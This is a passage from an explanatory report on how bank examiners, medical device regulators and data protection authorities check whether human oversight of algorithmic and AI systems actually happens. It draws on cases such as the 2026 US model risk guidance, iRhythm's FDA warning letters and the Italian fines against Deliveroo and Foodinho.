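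The booklet ended with a long questionnaire in which the examiner answered yes or no to questions such as whether the board encouraged effective challenge. The form had a column for document references, so the examiner could tie each "yes" to a document the bank had produced. Without those references, the examiner would have been relying on little more than what the bank said.

At the end of an examination, OCC examiners rated the quality of the bank's model risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. They combined this rating with the amount of risk and recorded whether the risk was rising, stable or falling. If substantive concerns remained unresolved and could seriously harm the bank, they expanded the examination with further verification. They then discussed the findings with management, obtained commitments to correct problems where necessary, and wrote the findings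 up formally. The FDIC's conclusions feed into the bank's overall supervisory rating.

These ratings cover the management of all the bank's models together. A bank could deserve a "satisfactory" rating even if the staff overseeing one of its lending systems approve the system's recommendations without checking them. An examiner would need to sample that system's decisions to find out, and the procedures largely leave the choice of sample to the examiner.

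### Sampling what the system did not flag

Examiners use a different method for systems that search for money laundering. These systems scan customers' transactions and raise an alert when one looks suspicious. Staff investigate the alerts and, if the activity still looks suspicious, file a Suspicious Activity Report with the authorities. A bank can truthfully say that a person reviews every alert, but nobody normally looks at the transactions that don't trigger one.

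Banks can test a credit model by waiting to see who defaults. The OCC explains that this is impossible for many models that detect money laundering, because nobody knows how much suspicious activity there was. The common alternative is to test above and below "the line", the threshold at which the system raises an alert.

In above-the-line testing, the bank measures how productive its alerts are, for example by counting how many are false, how many go to further review, and how many lead to a report. In below-the-line testing, staff sample activity that did not trigger an alert and investigate it as they would an alert. The bank uses the results to estimate how much the system misses and compares that estimate with the amount it has decided to tolerate.

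A bank might process a million transactions a month. Its monitoring system raises 2,000 alerts and investigators file reports on 100 of them, so 95% of the alerts are false. Staff then investigate 1,000 of the 998,000 transactions that raised no alert and find two that deserved a report. If the sample is typical, the system misses about 2,000 suspicious transactions a month, or 20 for each one it helps to catch, although the alert figures alone make it look overcautious.

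The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases. Even if staff had found no missed cases in the 1,000 transactions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, which would mean about 3,000 missed cases. To show with the same confidence that the system misses fewer than 100, they would have to investigate about 30,000 transactions and find no missed cases.

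Banks can reduce the work by sampling transactions that scored just below the alert threshold, where they expect most of the missed cases to be. They will probably find more missed cases per hour, but they will learn little about kinds of laundering that the system scores as normal. An examiner who sees a good result should therefore ask where the sample came from. The examiner should also ask who investigated it, because people who know that the system cleared a transaction may be inclined to clear it too.

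The method also requires a bank to look for its own failures. U.S. Bank, which US authorities penalised in 2018, had stopped such testing after it turned up missed cases. Examiners can ask when a bank last sampled below the line, what it found and what it changed as a result. If the bank found many missed cases and left the line where it was, its managers knew that investigators weren't seeing cases they needed to see.

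### The change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance to national banks, also withdrew the handbook booklet, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The FDIC rescinded the old guidance the same day, according to its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The FDIC's examination module from six months earlier cites the old guidance as a basis.

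| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| **Models** | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; no simple arithmetic, and no fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| **Effective challenge** | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
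| **Regular review** | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| **Overrides** | Evaluate the reasons, track the results | No passage on them |
| **Generative and agentic AI** | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| **Non-compliance** | Not addressed | No supervisory criticism |

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as starting a payment. These are the systems most like the products of frontier AI developers. Ordinary machine learning, such as a model that predicts defaults, is still covered. The Federal Reserve says in a footnote that banks should rely on their own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

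The narrower definition of a model may matter almost as much. Some money-laundering systems apply fixed rules, such as an alert for cash deposits above a certain amount, and these may now fall outside the guidance if they aren't based on statistical theory. The OCC's description of below-the-line testing was withdrawn with the handbook. The law still requires banks to detect and report suspicious activity, but examiners have less official text to cite when they ask how a bank knows what its system misses.

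The sentence about supervisory criticism partly restates an existing rule on the role of guidance, which it cites. In that rule, the OCC distinguishes regulations, which generally have the force of law, from guidance, which often gives examples of sound practice. Since 2021, the rule has barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for "non-compliance" with guidance. Examiners could still use the 2011 guidance to explain why they considered a practice unsound, and banks treated it almost as a requirement. The new text makes the guidance harder to use in that way. But the Federal Reserve says it may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

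The agencies said they had drawn on fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted to clarify the principles and fit the effort to each bank's risks, since a small bank with a few purchased models doesn't need as elaborate a system as a global bank. In 2025, the OCC had told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving".

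That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical standards, which would soon be out of date. It is a weaker reason to exclude the systems from broad principles such as effective challenge, because an informed, independent person with the power to force changes is at least as useful when the technology is new. CBA (2025), a comment from the Consumer Bankers Association to the White House's science office, said that the guidance's principles should apply to banks' use of AI and asked regulators to clarify how the guidance applied. Even this lobby group for the banks had not asked for the systems to be excluded from those principles.

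Critics object that banks now have to work out the hardest cases alone. The American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this argument, particularly about agentic AI. It also cites a report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak support because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical while AI is advancing so quickly, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway.

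Since November, examiners have been able to issue a matter requiring attention only for a breach of law or a threat of material financial harm, which strengthens the critics' case. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC revised its internal policy on these findings to match and published that policy for the first time. The agency may also take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices for which it would not act against a community bank, according to the same announcement.

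If an examiner finds that nobody has validated the model that sets credit limits for millions of cardholders, the examiner can probably still argue that this threatens serious losses. That argument would be harder to make about an AI agent that answers customers' complaints while the person supposed to oversee it approves everything, even though the claim of human oversight is just as false. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

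### What examiners can still use

Examiners' right to see records and question staff comes from federal law, so they can still ask every question in the withdrawn booklet. They can request an override log, a list of models that validators rejected, or the results of sampling below the line. But a bank that has none of these no longer departs from any current guidance on overrides, so the examiner has to explain from first principles why the gap matters.

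Some binding standards help examiners check human oversight of models. The federal banking agencies' safety and soundness standards call for appropriate internal controls, information systems and internal audit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. An examiner can show a refusal letter to the loan officer who supposedly made the decision and ask how the officer arrived at those reasons. If the officer can't answer, they may not have made the decision.

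Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely, even without new federal rules. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, describes detailed questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve about governance, vendors and "kill switches", which let a person shut a system down.

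When a bank says it has a kill switch, the examiner learns only that someone there believes it does. The examiner could also ask who may use it overnight, when the bank last tested it, and how the work would get done with the system off. The last question matters because staff will be very reluctant to stop a system if the bank has no substitute for it.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are too small to fall under the federal guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

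In autumn 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, the most direct replacement for the missing guidance. The framework uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. One of its 16 components is "Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Controls". A person in the loop usually approves an action before the system takes it, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. The OCC lists these controls both as a means of preventing unsafe actions and as part of monitoring and accountability. It separately lists assurance, meaning evidence that the controls continue to operate effectively.

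The framework suggests that banks classify a system mainly by the possible consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the system's power to act, and less by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This is a sensible way to decide where oversight matters most. But if a bank can lower a system's risk level by claiming human oversight, it has another reason to overstate it, so examiners have to check the claim before accepting the lower level.

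The OCC intends to update the framework regularly. It writes that controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow and calls its considerations "illustrative", so examiners have a list of subjects to raise but few fixed requirements to enforce. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, a claim of human oversight that readers cannot check.

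In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments from banks and the public. It may lead to new guidance, but it doesn't give examiners a standard to apply in the meantime.

### European rules on overrides

European Union law requires part of what the US agencies dropped from their guidance. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, banks with permission can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. These models grade borrowers by their risk of default, and the grades must also play an essential role in the bank's lending decisions.

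Article 174 requires these banks to complement a statistical model with human judgement and oversight. People must review the model's grades, try to find and limit errors caused by its weaknesses, and take into account relevant information that the model did not consider. The bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. Under the guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, a reviewer should likewise consider all the relevant data.

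Article 172 requires a bank to document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of the grading process and who approves this. The bank must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans performed, separately for each person. Suppose an officer moved 200 companies from a grade with an expected default rate of 4% to one with 1%, and eight of them defaulted within the year. That matches the model's 4% rate, so the officer's overrides did not improve the grading. Ten companies would be too few to show much.

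Such a record lets a supervisor see whether a particular person's judgement improved on the model. American examiners could ask for similar evidence under the 2011 guidance, but they couldn't cite a legal duty to keep it by name. The European record covers only the cases in which someone intervened. An officer who accepts every grade without reading the file leaves no overrides to analyse, so the supervisor has to rely on the general duty of review in Article 174.

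The idea comes from the Basel Committee's international capital standards and also appears in rules outside Europe. Paragraph CA-5.8.39 of Bahrain's banking rulebook similarly requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately.

EU Delegated Regulation 2022/439 also sets out how supervisors check these duties at banks that use their own rating models. Supervisors review policies, committee minutes and internal audit findings, and they interview staff. They may also test samples or run their own tests on the bank's data. This is close to the sequence in the OCC's withdrawn booklet, but an EU supervisor who finds that a bank has not recorded its overrides can cite a breach of the regulation. The rules apply only to credit ratings at banks with approved models, so they don't cover chatbots or fraud systems that freeze accounts.

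The UK's approach is broader but less binding. Supervisory statement SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, but covers all their models, including those that use AI. Like the 2011 American guidance, it calls for a model inventory and independent validation. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk, so supervisors know whom to question first if they doubt the bank's account of its oversight.

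## How medical device regulators check the clinician's role

Medical device regulators rarely meet the people who oversee an AI system, because their inspectors visit manufacturers rather than hospitals. But they can set the human's role before a product may be sold, which bank examiners generally can't do.

Suppose a company has written software that looks for large vessel occlusions, blockages of the brain's large arteries that are a common cause of stroke and have to be treated quickly. To sell the software to American hospitals, the company applies to the FDA. The application has to state what the software is for and what the doctor will do with its output.

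### Intended use

The answer becomes the device's intended use, which is the purpose and manner of use the FDA clears it for. The company could propose any of the roles in this table.

| Role of the software | What the doctor does | What would show that practice has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Triage alert** | Reads every scan, but reads the flagged ones sooner | Unflagged scans that nobody read; treatment decisions based on the alert alone |
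| **Second reader** | Reads the scan alone, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders | Logs in which the doctor opened the marks before recording a first opinion |
| **Sole reader** | Acts on the result without reading the image | Use on patients or for diseases outside the clearance |

Regulators rarely authorise software to read medical images alone. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, as the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker couldn't rely on a doctor to catch the software's mistakes, so the application had to rest on evidence about the software itself. The maker of a triage alert, by contrast, can argue that missing a blockage only delays the diagnosis, because a radiologist will read the scan anyway. That argument is sound if radiologists do read the scans, but the FDA can't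 observe this at the authorisation stage.

The official wording may describe the human role only briefly. The American company iRhythm makes the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days. Under the original clearance, the system's reports went to a user who would make a diagnosis "based on clinical judgment and experience". The phrase doesn't specify what qualifications the user needs or the minimum time they must spend reading a report.

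The FDA (2024) cleared a modified version in October 2024, and the new clearance no longer mentions the reviewer. This is apparently because it covers only the patch and its wireless gateway, and the software that analyses the recordings has its own clearance. An investigator who wants to know what human review a product depends on may have to read several clearances.

### Software that needs no clearance

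Some companies never have to apply because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. The fourth is independent review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the maker must also intend that clinicians do not rely primarily on the software's recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The stroke software can't use this exemption, because software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion. A program that reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic might qualify if it shows the doctor the test results and the treatment guideline behind its advice. If it shows only a risk score of 87%, the doctor can't check the basis for the advice.

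The FDA's guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January. The main change for human oversight since the 2022 guidance concerns time-critical decisions. Software for such decisions used to fail the third criterion, which covers the kind of support the software gives. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has moved this limit to the fourth criterion because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. One passage in the new guidance still applies the old reasoning to the third criterion, perhaps by mistake.

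Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to such software remains the same. Still, the limit on time-critical decisions makes more sense in its new place, because a nurse who has 30 seconds to act can't review the reasons for a recommendation, however clearly the screen sets them out. The FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so makers have to guess.

This criterion requires only that the software be designed to make independent review possible. Nobody has to show that doctors carry out that review. The company also decides whether its own product meets the criteria, much as New York employers decided whether the hiring law covered them. The FDA can disagree later, but only once it learns that the product exists.

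### Watching clinicians use the device

For a device that needs clearance, the FDA may want evidence that people can use it safely. In human factors validation, typical users carry out realistic tasks with the finished product under simulated conditions. Observers focus on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. They record errors and near misses, then ask participants why they happened.

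To test the stroke software, the maker might ask radiologists to work through a queue of scans while alerts arrive. One critical task would be to open a scan that the software did not flag and read it as carefully as any other. If a radiologist skips that scan and later says they took the lack of an alert to mean there was no blockage, the maker learns that its screen or instructions are misleading and can change them before the product goes on sale.

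The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so software for radiologists and neurologists would need about 30. If a problem affects 10% of users, a test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of revealing it at least once. That chance falls to about 54% for a problem that affects 5% of users and 14% for one that affects 1%.

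A test in which nobody makes a mistake is weak evidence that mistakes are rare. If all 15 participants make no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users, the maker would need 29 participants, and about 300 for a problem that affects 1%.

These figures also hold only if the problem can occur in the test. Doctors can't accept a wrong output if the simulation contains none, so observers won't see automation bias however many people take part. The participants also know they are being watched, and they haven't spent a year using a system that is nearly always right. Human factors validation is good at finding confusing screens and misunderstood alarms, but it can easily miss habits that take months to form.

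### Clinicians with and without the software

A reader study measures how accurately doctors and software perform as a team. Several doctors read the same scans with and without the software, often some weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. Researchers compare both sets of answers with the established diagnoses. Since 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have told device makers to focus on this team rather than on the model alone. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covered both usability and performance testing.

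If doctors perform better with software than without it, that doesn't prove they are overseeing it. In a hypothetical set of 100 scans that each show a blockage, doctors working alone find 80. The software flags 90, and doctors working alone would find eight of the ten it misses. If doctors using the software confirm all 90 flagged blockages and still find those eight, they find 98 in total. If they relax when no flag appears and find only two of the ten, they find 92, which is still more than the 80 they find alone.

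The maker can truthfully report an improvement on 80 in both cases. In the second case, though, the doctors have stopped catching most of the software's mistakes. To notice this, the FDA would need separate results for the scans on which the software was wrong. This example has only ten such scans, so a study large enough to prove an average benefit may be much too small to measure oversight.

Makers of triage software usually get FDA clearance without a reader study. They test how accurately the software flags scans and how quickly it sends an alert, assuming that the radiologist will read every scan as before. The FDA then has no evidence about whether the alerts change how radiologists read.

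Some clearances involve no clinical evidence. iRhythm did no clinical testing for the 2024 clearance of the Zio AT and relied on laboratory tests of the modified hardware. That may be reasonable for a new patch and gateway, but a hospital can't cite such a clearance as evidence that human reviewers catch the system's errors.

### Inspecting the maker

Once the product is on sale, FDA inspectors can compare the maker's promises with its records. They follow Compliance Program 7382.850, a manual the agency released three days before it changed its inspection method in February 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). The underlying Quality Management System Regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, according to the FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* (2026). The regulation governs how a company designs,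 produces and monitors its devices, but not how a hospital reads scans.

An inspector checking the clinician's role in the stroke software could start with the maker's risk file, which lists the ways the device could hurt someone and what the maker has done about each. One entry will be a missed blockage, and the safeguard listed for it may well be that a radiologist reads every scan. The inspector can ask how the maker knows this safeguard works. If the maker can point only to a sentence in the user manual, the safeguard is weak, because a written instruction doesn't ensure that anyone reads the scan.

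The inspector could then read the complaints. A hospital might have written that the software missed a blockage and that treatment started four hours late. The inspector should ask why no radiologist read the scan during those four hours, and whether the maker tried to find out, even if the maker's staff filed the complaint as normal performance because no such software catches everything. Similar complaints from several hospitals would suggest that doctors treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear. The company's internal audits and management reviews could show whether anyone there had noticed the pattern.

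At the end of the visit, the inspectors list their objections on a Form 483. These objections are not the FDA's final decision, and the company may dispute them. If the company's response doesn't satisfy the FDA, the agency may send a warning letter, which it publishes. The company normally has 15 business days to reply.

*QMSR Inspections*, a guide by the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that the first inspections under the new rules have produced familiar kinds of citations, although inspectors now reach them differently. Older cases therefore still give a fair idea of what inspectors find.

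### Heart recordings that never reached the reviewers

The Zio AT is an informative case because its maker, iRhythm, employs some of the human reviewers. In the process described in iRhythm's annual report for 2025, a technician and a doctor both check the algorithms' work. A patch typically collects about 1.5 million heartbeats from one patient, and algorithms produce preliminary findings from them. Technicians at the company's monitoring centres validate each report before it goes to the doctor who ordered the test. The Zio AT also transmits some recordings while the patient is still wearing it, so that technicians can alert the doctor to an abnormal rhythm.

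FDA inspectors visited iRhythm's site in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. The FDA's May 2023 warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), describes recordings that did not reach reviewers in time. The device could transmit only 100 events that the patient had marked by pressing a button and 500 that the software had detected. After that, it stopped sending data for review. The labelling didn't tell doctors about this limit.

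iRhythm had designed the limit so that few patients would reach it, but complaints showed that they reached it more often than expected. The company had known of such complaints since at least 2019. They included two deaths and significant arrhythmias that nobody had reported to the patients' doctors. The company's rules called for an investigation of critical complaints, but it had not opened one.

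Other recordings went unread because the patient's registration was incomplete. The system kept collecting data, but nobody could read it, even if it showed an abnormal heartbeat. iRhythm had known about this since 2017, and the inspectors confirmed 39 examples. The company replied that it needed the registration details to meet Medicare billing requirements.

The FDA inspectors found the problem by starting from complaints and working back to what the technicians had been given to review. The FDA did not fault how the technicians read the recordings, so a check of their finished reports might have found nothing wrong. Banks do something similar when they sample below the line, looking at transactions their investigators never saw.

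The inspectors also compared the device's intended use with iRhythm's advertising. The FDA had cleared the device for patients outside critical care who did not need real-time monitoring. On its website, iRhythm offered "near real-time monitoring" and described the device as suitable for high-risk patients. A delayed review that matters little to someone with occasional dizziness can be fatal for someone with a life-threatening arrhythmia. The FDA therefore treated the advertising as a change of intended use that needed a new clearance. Anyone can do this part of the check without legal powers by comparing a company's website with its clearance.

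iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was a limitation of the design and not a defect. The FDA answered that it became a defect once patients reached it more often than planned. The company also went back through 999,328 complaints and, as a result, filed 13 reports of deaths, injuries or malfunctions. The FDA still found two complaints that it should have reported.

The dates in the letter show how long a regulator may wait if it relies on such reports. iRhythm learned of the two deaths on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to report them to the FDA. The agency received one report 11 months after that date and the other more than 13 months after it, by which time the inspectors had been to Cypress.

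### The return visit

When inspectors returned to Cypress in July 2024, the FDA (2024) recorded that iRhythm had no procedure for calculating its algorithm's sensitivity, the share of real arrhythmias that the algorithm detects. The company had agreed to minimum levels in 2019 as part of a clearance, but it didn't set up a procedure to monitor them until the month of the inspection, and it had no record of evaluating them for 2023. Without knowing how many arrhythmias its algorithm misses, a company can't tell how much it relies on its technicians to find them.

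iRhythm's procedures also required staff to search customer service tickets for complaints that colleagues had misfiled. A manager told the inspectors that nobody had done this search since December 2022. In auditors' terms, the control may have had a sound design, but it had stopped operating five months before the warning letter arrived.

A second set of observations from the same month concerns the quality of the human review more directly. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a third-party summary of that form, reports that iRhythm had failed to adequately analyse about 4,014 complaints from May 2022 to July 2024 about technicians misreading heart data.

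That number is hard to interpret. iRhythm has produced more than 12 million patient reports since 2009, so the complaints may concern a very small share of them. But an error leads to a complaint only if someone notices it, and a doctor who trusts the report has little reason to check the recording. The summary also mentions misreadings by the algorithm, so the technicians may not have been the only source of error. It says the inspectors criticised the company for not investigating, but it gives no error rate for the technicians. iRhythm could have estimated one by having a second technician reread a random sample of recordings.

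The FDA could examine this work because the manufacturer had both the reviewers and their records on site, but the extent of its authority over them is unsettled. iRhythm warns investors that the agency might treat the technicians' work as part of the device and supervise it directly, because the FDA's definition of this type of product mentions activities of monitoring centres. It would be much harder to describe a hospital's own radiologists as part of a device.

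### A drug maker that did not check its AI

In April 2026, the FDA faulted a homeopathic drug manufacturer for failing to review paperwork that an AI system had written. The case is not a precedent for how doctors should review a device's output, but it shows what inspectors accept as evidence that nobody reviewed an AI system's work.

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cites the failure to review these documents as a violation of an existing rule on drug manufacturing. When inspectors pointed out in October 2025 that the company had not validated its production process before distributing its drugs, the owner replied that she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

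This reply was better evidence than any sign-off sheet, because a competent reviewer would have known that the law requires process validation and would have noticed that it was missing. The inspectors found the omission and asked about it, without needing an override rate or a log of review times. Inspectors of device makers can use the same method if they know the subject well enough to recognise such an omission.

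Purolea was an easy case because the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had sold products without testing them for harmful microbes. It has since stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the output. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

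### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU has no central agency that clears devices. A company that wants to sell the stroke software there hires a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the company's quality system and technical documents, including the evidence for the device's "intended purpose", the European term for intended use. If satisfied, it issues a certificate.

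Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the notified body then audits the maker at least once a year. It must also carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and it may visit the maker's suppliers. A surprise visit gives the company no time to tidy its complaint files or coach its staff. If iRhythm's auditors had arrived unannounced and asked for the latest search of customer service tickets, the staff could not have run one in preparation for the visit.

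The maker pays the notified body and can switch to another, which gives the auditors a commercial reason to be lenient. But they see the company every year, so they have more chances to notice when a promised check has lapsed.

An unannounced audit of the maker still provides no direct evidence about the radiologists. However, the regulation also requires makers to keep collecting evidence about how their devices perform after sale. A notified body could therefore ask the maker of the stroke software how often doctors at hospitals using it disagreed with the alerts, and whether the doctors or the alerts were correct. The maker would have to get these figures from the hospitals, which the auditors don't normally visit.

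### Inside the hospital

The stroke software now has clearance, and its maker has passed an inspection. The software's alerts can reach the stroke team before any radiologist has read the scan, and the team has good reason to act quickly.

The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, an April 2022 letter to healthcare providers, warned that information from real-world use suggested doctors might not know what such software is intended to do. The letter reminded them that the software only flags suspicious scans and cannot rule out a blockage. The software also leaves every scan in the radiologist's queue and may not examine every artery. A doctor who doesn't know which arteries it covers could be reassured by the lack of a flag for an artery it never checked.

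In the letter, the FDA didn't name any product or say how many hospitals had misused the software or whether any patient had been harmed. It asked doctors to keep the software's limits in mind and said it was working with the makers to inform doctors about them. It had few stronger options against the hospitals, because US law largely lets doctors decide how to use a legally marketed device. In July 2023, the FDA added a study of the software's real-world performance to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. The FDA had funded that study, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*.

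In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints. If he is right, further reminders will probably achieve little, since these doctors may know the rule but feel unable to wait for the radiologist.

The hospital's own records normally show when each scan was taken, when the radiologist reported on it and when treatment started. An investigator could take all the unflagged scans from one month, check that a radiologist read each of them, and compare the waiting times with those from before the hospital bought the software. If the typical wait for an unflagged scan had risen from 40 minutes to three hours, the software would have slowed care for the patients it missed, even though every scan stayed in the queue.

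FDA inspectors don't routinely collect such figures from hospitals. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, but when a doctor and the software both overlook a blockage, the hospital may well record an ordinary missed diagnosis. The maker then receives no complaint, so the next inspector finds no record of the error in its files.

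## How data protection authorities investigate claimed human decisions

Data protection authorities can investigate inside the organisation whose staff should be checking the AI system, which device inspectors rarely do. Under the GDPR, an employer or delivery company that uses software to make decisions about people is responsible for those decisions, so an authority can ask who the reviewers are, what they see on their screens and what they did in a particular case. However, investigations usually start late, and the firm may have kept no record of who looked at the decisions.

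### The course of an investigation

Procedures differ between countries, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, publishes its decisions in enough detail for readers to follow its investigations. In June and July 2019, its inspectors visited two food delivery companies: Deliveroo Italy, which had about 8,000 riders, and Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo. Both delivery companies used software to decide which riders could book shifts first and which rider received each order.

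An investigation can start with a complaint, a news report or a review of a whole sector. The Garante opened these two investigations on its own initiative.

The inspectors first asked how the systems worked and wrote the answers into official minutes. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) records that Deliveroo's riders booked their shifts on Mondays in three groups, at 11 am, 3 pm or 5 pm. A rider's group depended on how often they worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and how reliably they turned up. Foodinho gave each rider a score from 0 to 100, and riders with higher scores saw the booking calendar earlier. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) lists the weights: 35% each for work at busy times and for productivity, 15% for customers' ratings, 10% for completed deliveries and 5% for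 ratings from shops and restaurants.

The inspectors then had staff open the systems while they watched. At Foodinho, the general manager's login gave no access to the riders' scores, which were in a spreadsheet that the head of operations could open. Nobody had claimed that the general manager reviewed the scores, but the same test works on anyone who is said to review scores, because a reviewer whose login can't open a score can't have checked it.

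Investigators also ask for the data protection impact assessment. Neither Deliveroo nor Foodinho had written one for its riders' data. Deliveroo said its processing did not meet the criteria for one. Foodinho's parent company had also decided against one, but had no document to support that decision.

Both companies sent further documents within about a month. Foodinho's included descriptions of the algorithms that scored riders and assigned orders. Months later, the Garante sent each company a list of suspected violations, and both replied in writing.

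Deliveroo answered that its British parent completely controlled the profiling of riders. This defence was awkward because people in Italy could not fully oversee the system if they could not change how it ranked riders. Foodinho had told the inspectors that its scoring was generally automatic but staff could intervene manually, for example when a rider complained about a bad rating.

The Garante fined both companies in the summer of 2021, about two years after the visits. Deliveroo had to pay €2.5 million, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, and Foodinho €2.6 million, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms*. Both had violated Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which requires firms that may lawfully make solely automated decisions to let people obtain human intervention, express their view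 and contest the result. Wikilabour (2021), an Italian labour law site, explains that Foodinho had no procedures to secure these rights. Staff might have been able to change a rider's score, but riders had no dependable way to get staff to review it. The fines also covered many other violations, such as poor transparency, so they don't show how large a fine would be for a false claim of human review alone.

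### Two checklists for auditors

The UK's ICO has published an audit toolkit with a section on human review. This table lists some of its expectations, each with a way an investigator could check it.

| What the ICO expects | Possible cross-check |
|---|---|
| **A log of every override, with the reasons** | Whether the person concerned received the changed decision |
| **A manageable caseload** | Case numbers and staff rotas for the busiest days |
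| **Independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions** | Who sets their pay and targets, and what happened after they objected |
| **Checks that outside contractors review at the right stage and as directed** | The contractor's instructions, and the user accounts that closed the cases |
| **Suitable qualifications and training** | A reviewer's own explanation of a real case |

In *Human review*, the ICO expects firms to have a written plan for testing the system, with a sampling method, a sample size and an acceptable error rate. Senior managers should see the results. Because reviewers can introduce errors, firms should log what reviewers considered when making a decision and be able to reopen cases if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

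The log of reviewers' considerations is probably the most useful item for an investigator because, unlike an override log, it can also cover cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

The EDPS checklist of May 2026 is similar but adds ways to audit the people as well as the software. It suggests auditors sample a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Institutions should also periodically test how operators decide without the system's help, and record how often operators disagree with one another. When a decision has serious consequences, more than one person should review the case independently. Both checklists also mention planting misleading information or anomalies to see whether reviewers notice.

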